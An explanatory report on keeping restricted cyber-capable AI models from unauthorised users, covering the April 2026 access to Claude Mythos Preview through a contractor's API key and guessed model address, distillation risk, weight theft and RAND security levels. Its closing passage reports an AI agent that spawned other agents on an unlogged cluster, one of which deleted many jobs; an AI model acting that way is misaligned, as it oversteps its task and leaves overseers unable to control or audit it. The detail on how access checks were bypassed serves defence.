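# Keeping a restricted cyber-capable AI model from unauthorised users

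## What a restricted cyber model is and how outsiders could reach it

A restricted cyber model is an AI model that only approved users can run, because it can find and exploit flaws in software. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three large American AI developers, each restricted a model or some of its functions in this way. Defenders routinely look for flaws. They often write exploits too, which are programs that use a flaw to crash a machine, read its data or take control of it, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real and needs fixing. Attackers also find flaws and write exploits, but they don't fix the flaws. A developer that wants to give the model to defenders but not to attackers must therefore tell the two groups apart and enforce that distinction on its servers.

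### How a hosted model answers a request

A restricted cyber model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training, which are stored in large files on servers that the developer owns or rents. Customers never receive these files. Their software sends text over the internet to an endpoint, the network address at which the running model accepts requests, and the servers use the weights to compute an answer and send text back. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) calls such models closed-weight. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files, and anyone with enough hardware can then run the model themselves. Only a closed-weight model can stay restricted, because a developer that has published the weights can no longer control who uses them.

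A server should make at least two checks before it answers a request. The first is authentication, which establishes who is asking. The user or program presents a credential, such as a password, a hardware key or an API key (a secret string that lets a program send requests to a model). The second is authorisation, which establishes whether that identity may use this model, in this way, at this time. Developers can easily build the first check and neglect the second. An ordinary paying customer has a valid API key and so passes authentication. If the server checks nothing else, that customer can use the restricted model by putting the model's name in the request.

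Other safeguards are based on what users ask for, regardless of who they are. A blocking classifier is a separate program that reads requests or answers and stops those it judges dangerous. Developers also train the model itself to refuse certain work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company combines these methods for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. Classifiers have to catch what the model fails to refuse, and OpenAI later searches past use for signs of abuse. On the company's own set of jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's training, Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

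A popular model is also available through more than one service. Anthropic offered its restricted model of April 2026 through its own interface and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each cloud company has its own accounts and credentials, so the list of approved users has to be enforced in four places.

### Why developers withhold some models

That model was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, together with a programme for sharing it. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme. Eleven partners joined at launch: the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that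 build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic did not plan to offer Mythos Preview to the general public.

Anthropic's stated reason was that Mythos Preview had, over the preceding weeks, found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's own developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The public had to take most of these on trust, because Anthropic would not describe a flaw until it had been fixed. Three that maintainers had already patched serve as examples. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16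 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an outside assessment by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level exercises, in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden marker. Before April 2025, no model could complete any exercise at that level. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

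These networks were easier to attack than real ones because nobody was defending them and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it has access to the network, and left open whether it could beat a good defence. That is a narrower claim than the headlines suggested, though many hospitals and town councils presumably run such systems. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by May a newer version of the model was finishing the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed, in 3 of 10 attempts, a second simulation that the April version had failed.

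Price would keep few attackers out. The institute allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that developers count to measure use. Once participants' free use ran out, Anthropic charged them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those rates, an attempt that used the full allowance would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on the mix of input and output. A modest criminal group could find that money, so keeping such groups out depends on the access restriction.

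Anthropic's case for restricting Mythos Preview is that the model would help defenders a great deal if they had it first. Happe and colleagues state a more general principle, that developers ought to withhold a tool if it helps malicious users much more than it helps defenders. Anthropic never claimed that Mythos Preview was such a tool. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, the company expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and said they might release them without safeguards. On this view, the restriction gives defenders a head start of about a year at most.

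The head start may not be worth so much, for two reasons. First, rivals may have been closer than Anthropic supposed. Happe and colleagues describe GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same month as Mythos Preview, as comparable in ability, although the newer Mythos version did better in the institute's May tests. Second, finding flaws early helps only if somebody repairs them. Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by 22 May, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and verifying, reporting and patching them had become the slow part. Neither point makes the restriction useless. Slow patching, if anything, makes a leak worse, because an outsider who ran the same model on the same software in those months could expect to find many of the same holes still open.

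The restriction also keeps the model from defenders who are not on the list. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, most of them providers of critical infrastructure, bringing the total to around 200. In the same announcement, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools. It said it could not open the model to all of them because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer yet had safeguards strong and precise enough to block misuse without blocking defence.

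The other two developers restricted access differently. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached the level it calls Critical. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. During one test, Astra found and used two zero-day flaws while building an exploit. OpenAI still planned to release the model widely and restrict only its most advanced cyber functions, first to a small group of testers and then to users of Daybreak Blue, an access level for defensive work.

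In September, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted security experts, through the Fairwind Program. According to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*, it meant to use their feedback to strengthen the safeguards and then widen access. In mid-October, it released Argon to paying customers. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* reported that vetted defenders in the Fairwind Program get a version without the cyber guardrails. Anthropic had adopted a similar split by June, with a guarded public model, Fable 5, and the less restricted Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a two-tier system.

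What an outsider has to do depends on the design. When a developer withholds the whole model, the outsider has to reach the endpoint and get past its checks. Under a two-tier system, members of the public already have accounts and can send requests to the guarded version repeatedly. An outsider can try to take over an approved user's account, or use an ordinary one to look for wording that gets past the refusals and classifiers.

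### What an outsider could obtain

The least an outsider can gain is use of the running model, for example with a stolen credential or through a server that skips the authorisation check. This is bad but largely reversible, because the weights stay where they were and every request still passes through machines that the developer or its cloud partners control. The developer can stop the use by cancelling the credential, closing the account or taking the endpoint offline. If it has kept records, it can also read what the intruder asked.

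Closing an intruder's account does not take back the answers the model has already given. An exploit it wrote will keep working until the software's maintainers repair the flaw and users install the repair. Records of what the intruder did can help the developer warn the maintainers about the flaws the intruder found, as well as investigate the intrusion.

Theft of the weights is much more serious than other unauthorised access because the thief can run the model on any suitable hardware, without an endpoint, credential or account that the developer could cancel. Security specialists call copying weights or other secrets out of a developer's systems exfiltration, and RAND, an American research organisation, grades developers' defences against it on a scale from SL1 to SL5. The blocking classifiers are separate programs that stay on the developer's servers unless the thief takes them too.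 The model's trained refusals are part of the weights, but anyone who has the weights can weaken those refusals with further training. The thief can also copy the weights and pass them on.

After a theft, the developer can only limit the damage. It can close the route the thief used, tell the authorities, and warn likely victims. It could also give more defenders the model immediately, because attackers already have it. The stolen copy will eventually fall behind newer models, but it will stay as dangerous to unpatched systems as it was on the day of the theft, and many systems go unpatched for years.

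An outsider may also copy some of the model's abilities without access to its weights, through distillation, which means training a second model on the first model's answers. The outsider sends a large number of requests, perhaps asking the model to find the flaw in one program after another and explain its reasoning, and collects the replies as training examples. The copy is usually partial, because the second model learns mostly what the replies cover and may be too small to absorb all of it. Small size may be less of a limit than it once was, however. Happe and colleagues note that attacks run by AI required the largest models until recently, and cite newer research in which small models achieved competitive results.

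Distillation requires sending requests to the model, so the developer has a chance to interrupt it. The developer can look for accounts that send unusually many requests or send them in suspiciously regular patterns, and close them before they collect enough answers to be very useful. Once someone has enough answers, the developer is in nearly as weak a position as after a theft, because it can recall neither the answers nor a model trained on them. Approving users does not in itself prevent distillation, because an approved organisation can save answers as easily as an intruder can, and the developer may have only a contract to stop it.

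### A rule and its enforcement

A contract of that kind is a policy, which states who may do what. Enforcement makes a forbidden act fail, or at least makes it difficult, when somebody ignores the policy. The programme that took over Project Glasswing's members in October 2026 contains both. In its most powerful tier, an organisation may have up to 25 approved users, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). If an organisation that uses Anthropic's own developer console exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number comes down, so enforcement there doesn't depend on the organisation's honesty. The organisation must also attest that it runs background checks, but Anthropic relies on its word for this, and a false statement does not by itself cut off access.

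Even the enforced limit covers less than the policy behind it, because it counts accounts rather than people. If one of the 25 lends a colleague a laptop that is already logged in, the count stays at 25 and the model answers the colleague. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out a similar rule that partners may not share or sell their access. Whether a partner can share it anyway depends on how Google's servers recognise a user. Project Glasswing also had a list of approved organisations from its first day, but a small group outside the list reached Mythos Preview that day, apparently by guessing its address, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

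## How outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Someone who guesses a server's address still needs the server to accept their request. Bloomberg and Anthropic have given different reasons why a server accepted unauthorised requests for Mythos Preview. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a chat group had used a contractor's credentials. Anthropic said in August that contractors had obtained an API key through a software flaw. The two accounts may describe the same incident, but this is an inference.

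### From the announcement to Bloomberg's report

A security lapse left details of the model in a publicly accessible database, which led Fortune, an American business magazine, to reveal the model's existence before Anthropic announced it. The database exposed information about the model but did not let anyone run it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) mentions this episode in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* but does not connect it with the later access.

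A leak from Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI models, seems to have mattered more. Hackers had broken into the company and obtained information about Anthropic's past practices, some of which apparently showed how Anthropic forms the addresses of its models. By April this material was publicly available, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, so the group could have used it without taking part in the breach. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (2026) attributes the access to a chain of breaches of third-party tools.

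Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Its *System Card* (2026), dated the same day, calls the model the company's most capable so far. A handful of people told Bloomberg that they first used it that day. They belong to a private Discord chat channel for gathering information about unreleased AI models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used this person's credentials together with the Mercor material to find the model and get in.

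The group kept using the model regularly for two weeks. It gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access, but the date of first use is less certain because it depends on the group's word. The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its report on 21 April. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* points out that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect critical American computer systems, did not have access at that time.

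Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that vendor's systems or affected Anthropic's core systems. The company confirmed only the investigation and did not say who had used the model or how.

Press accounts of Bloomberg's report differ in emphasis. The Next Web and Tech Brew put the guessed address first, which makes it sound as if anyone who knew the naming pattern could have got in. SiliconANGLE and The Decoder put the contractor's credentials first. The credentials were probably harder to get than the address, since the naming pattern was already public. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) adds that unauthorised users exploited shared accounts and API keys belonging to vendors that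 had access for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). Hackread attributes this claim to Bloomberg, but The Next Web, Quiroz-Gutierrez, The Decoder and Tech Brew all relay the same report without it, so the claim warrants some caution.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen. He said that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and that each new company made a leak more likely. That is a fair worry about Project Glasswing in general, but these outsiders reportedly gained access through a contractor working for Anthropic, and having fewer partners would not have closed that route.

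### Anthropic's account in August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is one of the company's periodic assessments of the dangers its models pose. It covers events up to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the report's account of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview.

In April, someone outside Anthropic tipped the company off. Anthropic then confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. They worked for data-labelling vendors, which pay people to write or rate training examples. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) places the flaw in a data collection platform. The contractors used the key to reach models outside their assigned work. The route was open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available through it for roughly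 two. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day.

The contractors could hold unrestricted conversations with the model, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a newsletter's commentary on Anthropic's report. It locates the incident in section 4.5.8.2.1 of the report, in the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, even though Anthropic withheld the model because of its cyber abilities. This is probably because offensive cyber is not one of the threat models in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, and has no chapter of its own in the report. The placement affects what we can learn from the account, because Anthropic assessed the incident mainly for the help that the contractors might have got with biological weapons.

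### One incident or two

In both accounts, the access took place in April in a vendor's systems, and a contractor reached Mythos Preview along with other Anthropic models. The periods are also similar. The group reportedly first used the model fourteen days before Bloomberg's article, and the contractors' route gave access to it for about two weeks. Anthropic seems to have learned of the access from outside the company both times.

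The two accounts also differ. In Anthropic's account, the contractors worked for data-labelling vendors, whereas the Discord member worked for a firm that evaluates models, though some firms may do both. Anthropic describes a software flaw and an API key, while most accounts of Bloomberg's report describe a member's own credentials and a guess. The summaries of the *Risk Report* mention only contractors, not a Discord channel or outside friends.

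Most of this could fit a single sequence of events. A contractor might have obtained the key through the flaw and shared it with the group, which then used the Mercor material to work out where to send requests. Hackread's mention of API keys would fit this sequence. The report that the group still had access is also compatible with Anthropic's 90 minutes, if the group demonstrated the model to Bloomberg before Anthropic heard about the access.

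None of the three summaries, by The Next Web, ai.rud.is and thezvi, connects the contractors' API key with the group in Bloomberg's report. A single incident is perhaps more likely than two, because two would mean that separate groups reached the same restricted model through Anthropic's vendors in the same month. But if there were two incidents, the 90 minutes apply only to the contractors, and there is no public figure for how long the Discord group kept its access after 21 April.

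### Which checks let the requests through

The naming pattern offered little protection. Every program that uses a model needs its address, so addresses end up in configuration files and manuals, and former contractors remember them. A random address would have been harder to guess and might have gained Anthropic some time, but it would still have needed a server that rejected unauthorised users who found the address.

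Authentication may well have worked as designed. The server received a real contractor's credentials in Bloomberg's version and a valid API key in Anthropic's. A server that checks only the key cannot distinguish its rightful holder from someone who copied it. A hardware key, which a user must physically possess, would have made it harder for a contractor to lend access to friends elsewhere, but the contractor could still have typed in requests for them. The press accounts do not specify what kind of credentials the Discord member had.

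In Anthropic's account, the failure occurred before any request reached the server, when the data collection platform let contractors obtain a key they were not supposed to have. Stronger passwords for the contractors would not have prevented this. The summaries leave out what the flaw was and who was meant to have the key, so it is hard to know whether the vendor or Anthropic could more easily have prevented the theft.

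The authorisation check should have refused the contractors. Anthropic had assigned them to particular work, but the key also opened models outside that work. One plausible explanation is that the platform used a single key for all the models it offered and limited each contractor only through on-screen menus. Anyone who extracted the key could then have bypassed the menus. The summaries do not confirm this, and the cause may have been something else, such as an overly broad permission list.

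Bloomberg's version makes it less clear whether the contractor was authorised to use Mythos Preview. If the contractor's firm was evaluating the model, the contractor may have been entitled to use it, and the failure was that other people could use the same credentials. But someone assigned to test the model would hardly have needed to guess its location. The guess suggests that the contractor had permission to use other Anthropic models and that the server did not check separately for permission to use this one.

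Separating the models would also have helped. Summer Fowler, an adviser quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), recommends tight segmentation of vendors, which means dividing systems so that someone who gets into one part cannot reach the rest. The timing in Anthropic's account supports her advice. The route was open for several weeks, but Mythos Preview was reachable through it for only about two, presumably the last two. If so, contractors could already exploit the flaw when the model was added. Anthropic could have kept the model off the platform until somebody had tested whether contractors could reach models they had not been assigned. Such a test might have missed the flaw, but the delay alone would have reduced the exposure.

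Fowler also recommends credentials that expire quickly. A key that worked for only a few hours would have been useless for most of those weeks, unless the contractors could exploit the flaw again to get a new one. It is unclear from the summaries whether they could, and therefore how much a shorter expiry time would have helped. It would at least have limited the damage if the contractors had passed a key to other people.

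A server can also refuse requests that come from unapproved networks or devices. We don't know whether this check existed. According to ai.rud.is, the contractors' access ran through the vendor environment, not the production API that Anthropic's ordinary customers use. This doesn't establish where the requests came from. If members of the Discord group connected from their own computers, the vendor's system must have accepted outside connections. If the contractor relayed their requests from a work computer, a network restriction would have made no difference.

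Blocking classifiers could not have made up for the missing access checks. The group reportedly asked for a simple website, and even good classifiers would have let that request through because nothing in it shows that the sender is unauthorised. The route, like contractor traffic generally, had no blocking biological classifiers. It is unclear from the summaries whether any cyber classifiers were running.

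Revocation, by contrast, seems to have worked by Anthropic's account, although the company could start only after the outside tip. Fowler asks for logs that show who logged in, which model they used and why. Such logs could have revealed that contractors were using a model outside their assignment, if a person or program had compared their use with their assignments. It is unclear from the published accounts whether Anthropic or its vendors had such records and overlooked them.

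### What the outsiders obtained and what they did with it

According to Anthropic, the contractors did not take model weights, reach customer data or breach its core networks. The summaries cite no outside investigator who checked this. The claim about weights is credible, because an API key normally gives no access to the weight files. The only assurance about the Discord group dates from April, when Anthropic said it had found no sign of access beyond the vendor's environment but was still investigating.

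Bloomberg's unnamed source said that members of the group had not used the model for cybersecurity and had given it harmless jobs such as building simple websites. The group said it was motivated by curiosity. Its screenshots and demonstration are much better evidence that it had access than that it avoided cyber tasks, because they cannot show everything that several people did over two weeks.

There is still reason to believe the source. A group that was finding valuable flaws would have had little to gain by telling a reporter, since publicity was likely to end its access. But the source had an obvious reason not to mention any attacks, and might not have known what every other member did.

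The group would not have needed security training to build exploits with the model. The Next Web reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model in the evening to find ways to run code on other people's machines and had working exploits by morning. On the day of Bloomberg's report, Mozilla said it had used a preview of the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. If the source is right that the group held back, it did so by choice, since it had the same kind of tool for two weeks.

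Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) offers some support for that account. It describes cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, all involving less capable Claude models, and says that the company found no malicious activity on Mythos. It credits safeguards that greatly reduce the model's ability to do harmful cyber work. This is a general statement about nine months of investigations. It can cover only what Anthropic could see, and the company had needed a tip to discover the contractors' access.

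thezvi reports that Anthropic reviewed the contractors' logs and concluded that the risk was low. That conclusion presumably concerns biological weapons, given the chapter in which the incident appears. The logs might also provide better evidence of whether anyone asked for exploits, but none of the three summaries includes a finding on that point.

Distillation worries thezvi more than biological misuse. According to ai.rud.is, the *Risk Report* counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them measurably improves a model at high-risk tasks such as cyber-offence. Collecting that many in two weeks would require about 700 transcripts a day. A few people trying out website designs by hand would produce far fewer, but a simple program could easily reach that rate. No published account gives the number of requests the contractors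 or the Discord group sent.

Bloomberg's source said that the group could use several unreleased Anthropic models besides Mythos Preview, and the contractors' API key also gave access to more than one model. The published accounts do not name the others.

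## Deciding which attackers to keep out and listing every route to the model

A developer cannot keep every attacker out, so it first has to decide which ones its defences must stop. According to published accounts, a few contractors and some enthusiasts from a chat channel used Mythos Preview without authorisation in April 2026. A criminal gang would have more money and skill. A foreign intelligence service could also bribe staff or tap communications, and stopping it would require the developer to spend far more on equipment and accept much slower work.

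### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a widely accepted guide to this choice, sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and defines a security level to match each. A system is at SL3, for example, if it can probably stop the third class. The report draws on interviews with more than 30 experts, including government specialists and security staff from AI companies. The resources in the table come from RAND's definitions, which are reprinted in a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

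| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Example | A measure it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist who tries the same attack on many companies at random | A record of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A freelance hacker looking for an easy target | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops |
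| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but already has access | A well-known ransomware gang, or a disgruntled researcher | A programme for detecting insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state or similar institution, in a standard operation | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers such as legal cover | A foreign intelligence agency's routine operation | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave |
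| SL5 | Leading state, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | One of the few operations that such a state cares about most | Stored weights on a completely isolated network |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, but no level stops every attempt. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 is likely to thwart most attacks by the class of attacker its level is designed for, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5.

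RAND's estimates of what attackers can do are also for a single operation, and an attacker who runs many is more likely to succeed at least once. If a defence stops 95 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten will get through about 40 percent of the time. RAND thinks the leading states can run more than 100 operations of the fourth class a year, presumably against many different targets.

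The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. A developer aiming for the higher levels therefore has less reliable advice to follow.

Ranking attackers on one scale also mixes up money and access. The Discord group in Bloomberg's account seems to have had little money, but it had a contractor's credentials. RAND puts insiders in the third class, however little money they have, because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a syndicate. It leaves them out of SL2 and calls them one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. A developer that stopped at SL2 because it expected only hobbyists would have had no plan for a hobbyist with an insider's help.

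AI models may also be changing what each class of attacker can do. RAND warned that some attacks could become much easier over time, and Anthropic engineers without security training have since used Mythos Preview to produce working exploits overnight. An amateur with access to such a model may be at least as capable as the professionals in RAND's second class. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects in its August *Risk Report* that AI models' abilities will improve faster than developers' defences. If so, a developer that chose its security level in 2024 ought to reconsider it.

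### The ways to reach the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, which are methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, and sorts them into nine groups. Several groups cover ordinary computer intrusion. Attackers can run their own code on the developer's machines, for example through an unpatched flaw. They can also steal or guess credentials, break the access control system, or bypass it by finding a less secure copy of the weights. Another group covers attacks specific to AI, such as distillation and requests that trick the server into executing code.

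The other groups extend well beyond hacking. One covers reaching hard-to-access data or networks by wiretapping or by picking up the signals that equipment gives off. Another covers physical entry, from planting a small device in an office to an armed break-in. Attackers can also go through the supply chain, meaning the vendors, equipment and outside code the developer depends on. Finally, they can recruit people by bribery or extortion, or get one of their own hired. Some of these methods are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

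Deciding which attackers to keep out shortens this list. When it announced the study, RAND (2024) gave the example of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs AI models. Against an average technology company with basic security, an amateur might have a less than 20 percent chance of doing this, and the most capable state more than 80 percent. Eight of the 38 vectors are probably feasible only for states. A developer that has decided to stop criminals and insiders can leave those eight until later, but it still has to deal with the other 30, because an attacker needs only one that works.

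### What the levels leave out

RAND studied only the theft, copying and imitation of weights. It explicitly excluded the misuse of legitimate APIs, the interfaces through which customers send requests. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this limit clearer by renaming RAND's scale "weight SLs". They add a separate scale for research ideas and note that a company might reasonably aim for a different level on each.

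A developer can therefore score well on RAND's scale and still let an unauthorised person use the running model. According to Anthropic, the contractors in April used Mythos Preview without taking any weights. A cap on outgoing data would not have stopped them, because the model's answers are tiny compared with its weight files. An isolated vault for the stored copies of the weights would not have stopped them either, because they didn't need to open it.

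The two problems overlap a little. RAND counts distillation as a way of copying a model, so SL3 limits how many requests one credential can make and includes monitoring for malicious requests. These measures might also slow an unauthorised user. But a person who stays under the limit and asks ordinary questions will look like a customer, and RAND's levels do not cover whether that person should be one.

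The developer of a restricted cyber model has to choose which attacker to plan for twice, once for the running model and once for the weights. RAND leaves the choice to the developer, but suggests considering how dangerous the model is and whether people can get similar abilities elsewhere. For the running model, insiders and crime syndicates seem to be the minimum to plan for. Criminals have an obvious use for exploits, and in April it became clear that contractors could get in. The case for planning against states is stronger for the weights, because a theft can't be undone and a state could justify spending millions on it. That case weakens if a rival is about to publish a comparable model, since the state could then download that one instead.

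A restricted model may share its weights with a public one, which complicates the choice of which attackers to keep out. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's public Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5 but broader blocking classifiers. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5, so every server that holds the public model needs the same protection as the restricted one.

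Stricter control of users also makes stealing the model's weights more attractive. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic says in its report that it expects this to happen as it verifies customers more strictly and makes distillation harder. An attacker who could once have easily misused an account may now decide that stealing the weights is worth the effort. A developer that tightens its list of users should review its protection of the weights at the same time.

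### How well OpenAI and Anthropic protect their weights

The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its requests for comment, according to the Reuters account carried by Daily Sabah. That account does not say who assessed the companies or which measures they lacked. The rating describes how well the companies could resist an attack, and newmoney's Greek summary of the *Financial Times* report points out that it is not a finding that anyone has stolen a model.

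One named expert gives a similar assessment. Brianna Rosen, research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and a former White House National Security Council official, has studied both companies' security. She told the Financial Times that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She considers this well below what they would need against a state as capable as China, according to Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Her view makes the report more credible, although she may have relied on some of the same information as the unnamed sources.

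Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments. As reported, this reply does not dispute the rating. Neither Gupta nor the Free Press Journal (2026) gives a reply from OpenAI. The nearest thing to one is a 2025 Financial Times report, relayed by Babel's *FT*, in which company sources described OpenAI's tighter security, including fingerprint checks and a rule that nothing connects to the internet without specific approval. Those are serious measures, but RAND's levels depend on having no weak route, and a list of strong measures cannot show that no weak route remains.

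According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* says the company designed its protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. The report excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who combine several previously unknown flaws, and says no leading AI developer, including Anthropic, can yet withstand them. In a May 2025 report on the same protections, Anthropic likewise claimed to protect its model weights only against attackers who do not work for states.

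This concession is broadly consistent with the reported rating, since a company that excludes state attackers from its security plans is not claiming SL4. Anthropic also excludes sophisticated insiders, which suggests that it may fall short of SL3 as well, because RAND's third class includes insiders with considerable access, such as a senior member of the research team. This is an inference, since the two definitions of an insider may not match exactly. In its own policy, Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry than it has achieved itself. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy recommends SL4 and protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

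Progress since 2025 seems modest. In May of that year, Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security* that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force that wants American developers to be able to reach SL5, called this a personal estimate because nobody publishes the actual levels. If that estimate and the December report are both right, OpenAI and Anthropic rose by at most about one level in 18 months, while their models became far more useful to attackers.

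Rosen and Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, both want the government more involved. Rosen thinks the companies need classified threat assessments and official expertise, and Neuberger thinks the law should require them to do more. According to the Free Press Journal, Rosen believes better security would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting what employees can reach. This could slow the companies' research, which is a real objection. Until the companies accept that slowdown, the restriction on a cyber model will probably keep the weights from most criminals who want them, but may not stop a determined state.

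### A register of every route

Once the developer has decided which attackers to keep out, it needs to know how they could get in. It can record this in a route register, a table with one row for each way of reaching the model or its weights. The example below is for an imaginary developer that has just restricted a cyber model to 60 partner organisations. All the figures are invented.

| Route | Users | Credential | Safeguards active | Logging | Owner |
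|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 140 researchers and engineers, and the AI agents they run | Hardware key and company laptop | Trained refusals only | All requests, except on one research cluster | Head of research |
| Partners | 60 organisations, up to 25 people each | One API key per organisation | Refusals and blocking classifiers | All requests | Head of partnerships |
| Cloud platforms | Partners that buy through two cloud companies, and those companies' administrators | Cloud account | Refusals and blocking classifiers | The cloud companies keep the logs and send a weekly copy | Cloud manager |
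| Contractors | 3,000 raters at two vendors | One API key inside the rating platform | Refusals only | Time of each request, but no names | Data team |
| Evaluators | 12 testers at two firms | API key that expires after 30 days | None, on purpose | All requests | Safety team |
| Backups | Four storage administrators | Password and phone code | None apply, because these are stored files | Every file opened | Infrastructure team |
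| Older test systems | Unknown | Shared password from February | Unknown | Off | Nobody |

The users column lists at most 1,500 people across all the partners and 3,000 contracted raters. If the developer vets its partners carefully but leaves the vendors to vet the contractors, it has checked only about a third of the people it can count. The raters also share a single key, so the server cannot tell them apart, and the developer cannot cancel the key for one rater without cutting off the rest.

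The developer can then test each row against the attackers it has chosen. A syndicate in RAND's third class, which has up to $1 million, could offer one of the raters $50,000 to extract the platform's key. Getting a hardware key and a laptop from a member of staff would probably be harder, and somebody would be more likely to notice they were missing. This suggests the developer should spend its next month on the contractor row, even though the staff row gives more powerful access.

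A row should also record its exceptions, even ones that seem minor, such as the research cluster in the staff row. ai.rud.is describes a case at Anthropic in which an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were gone. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

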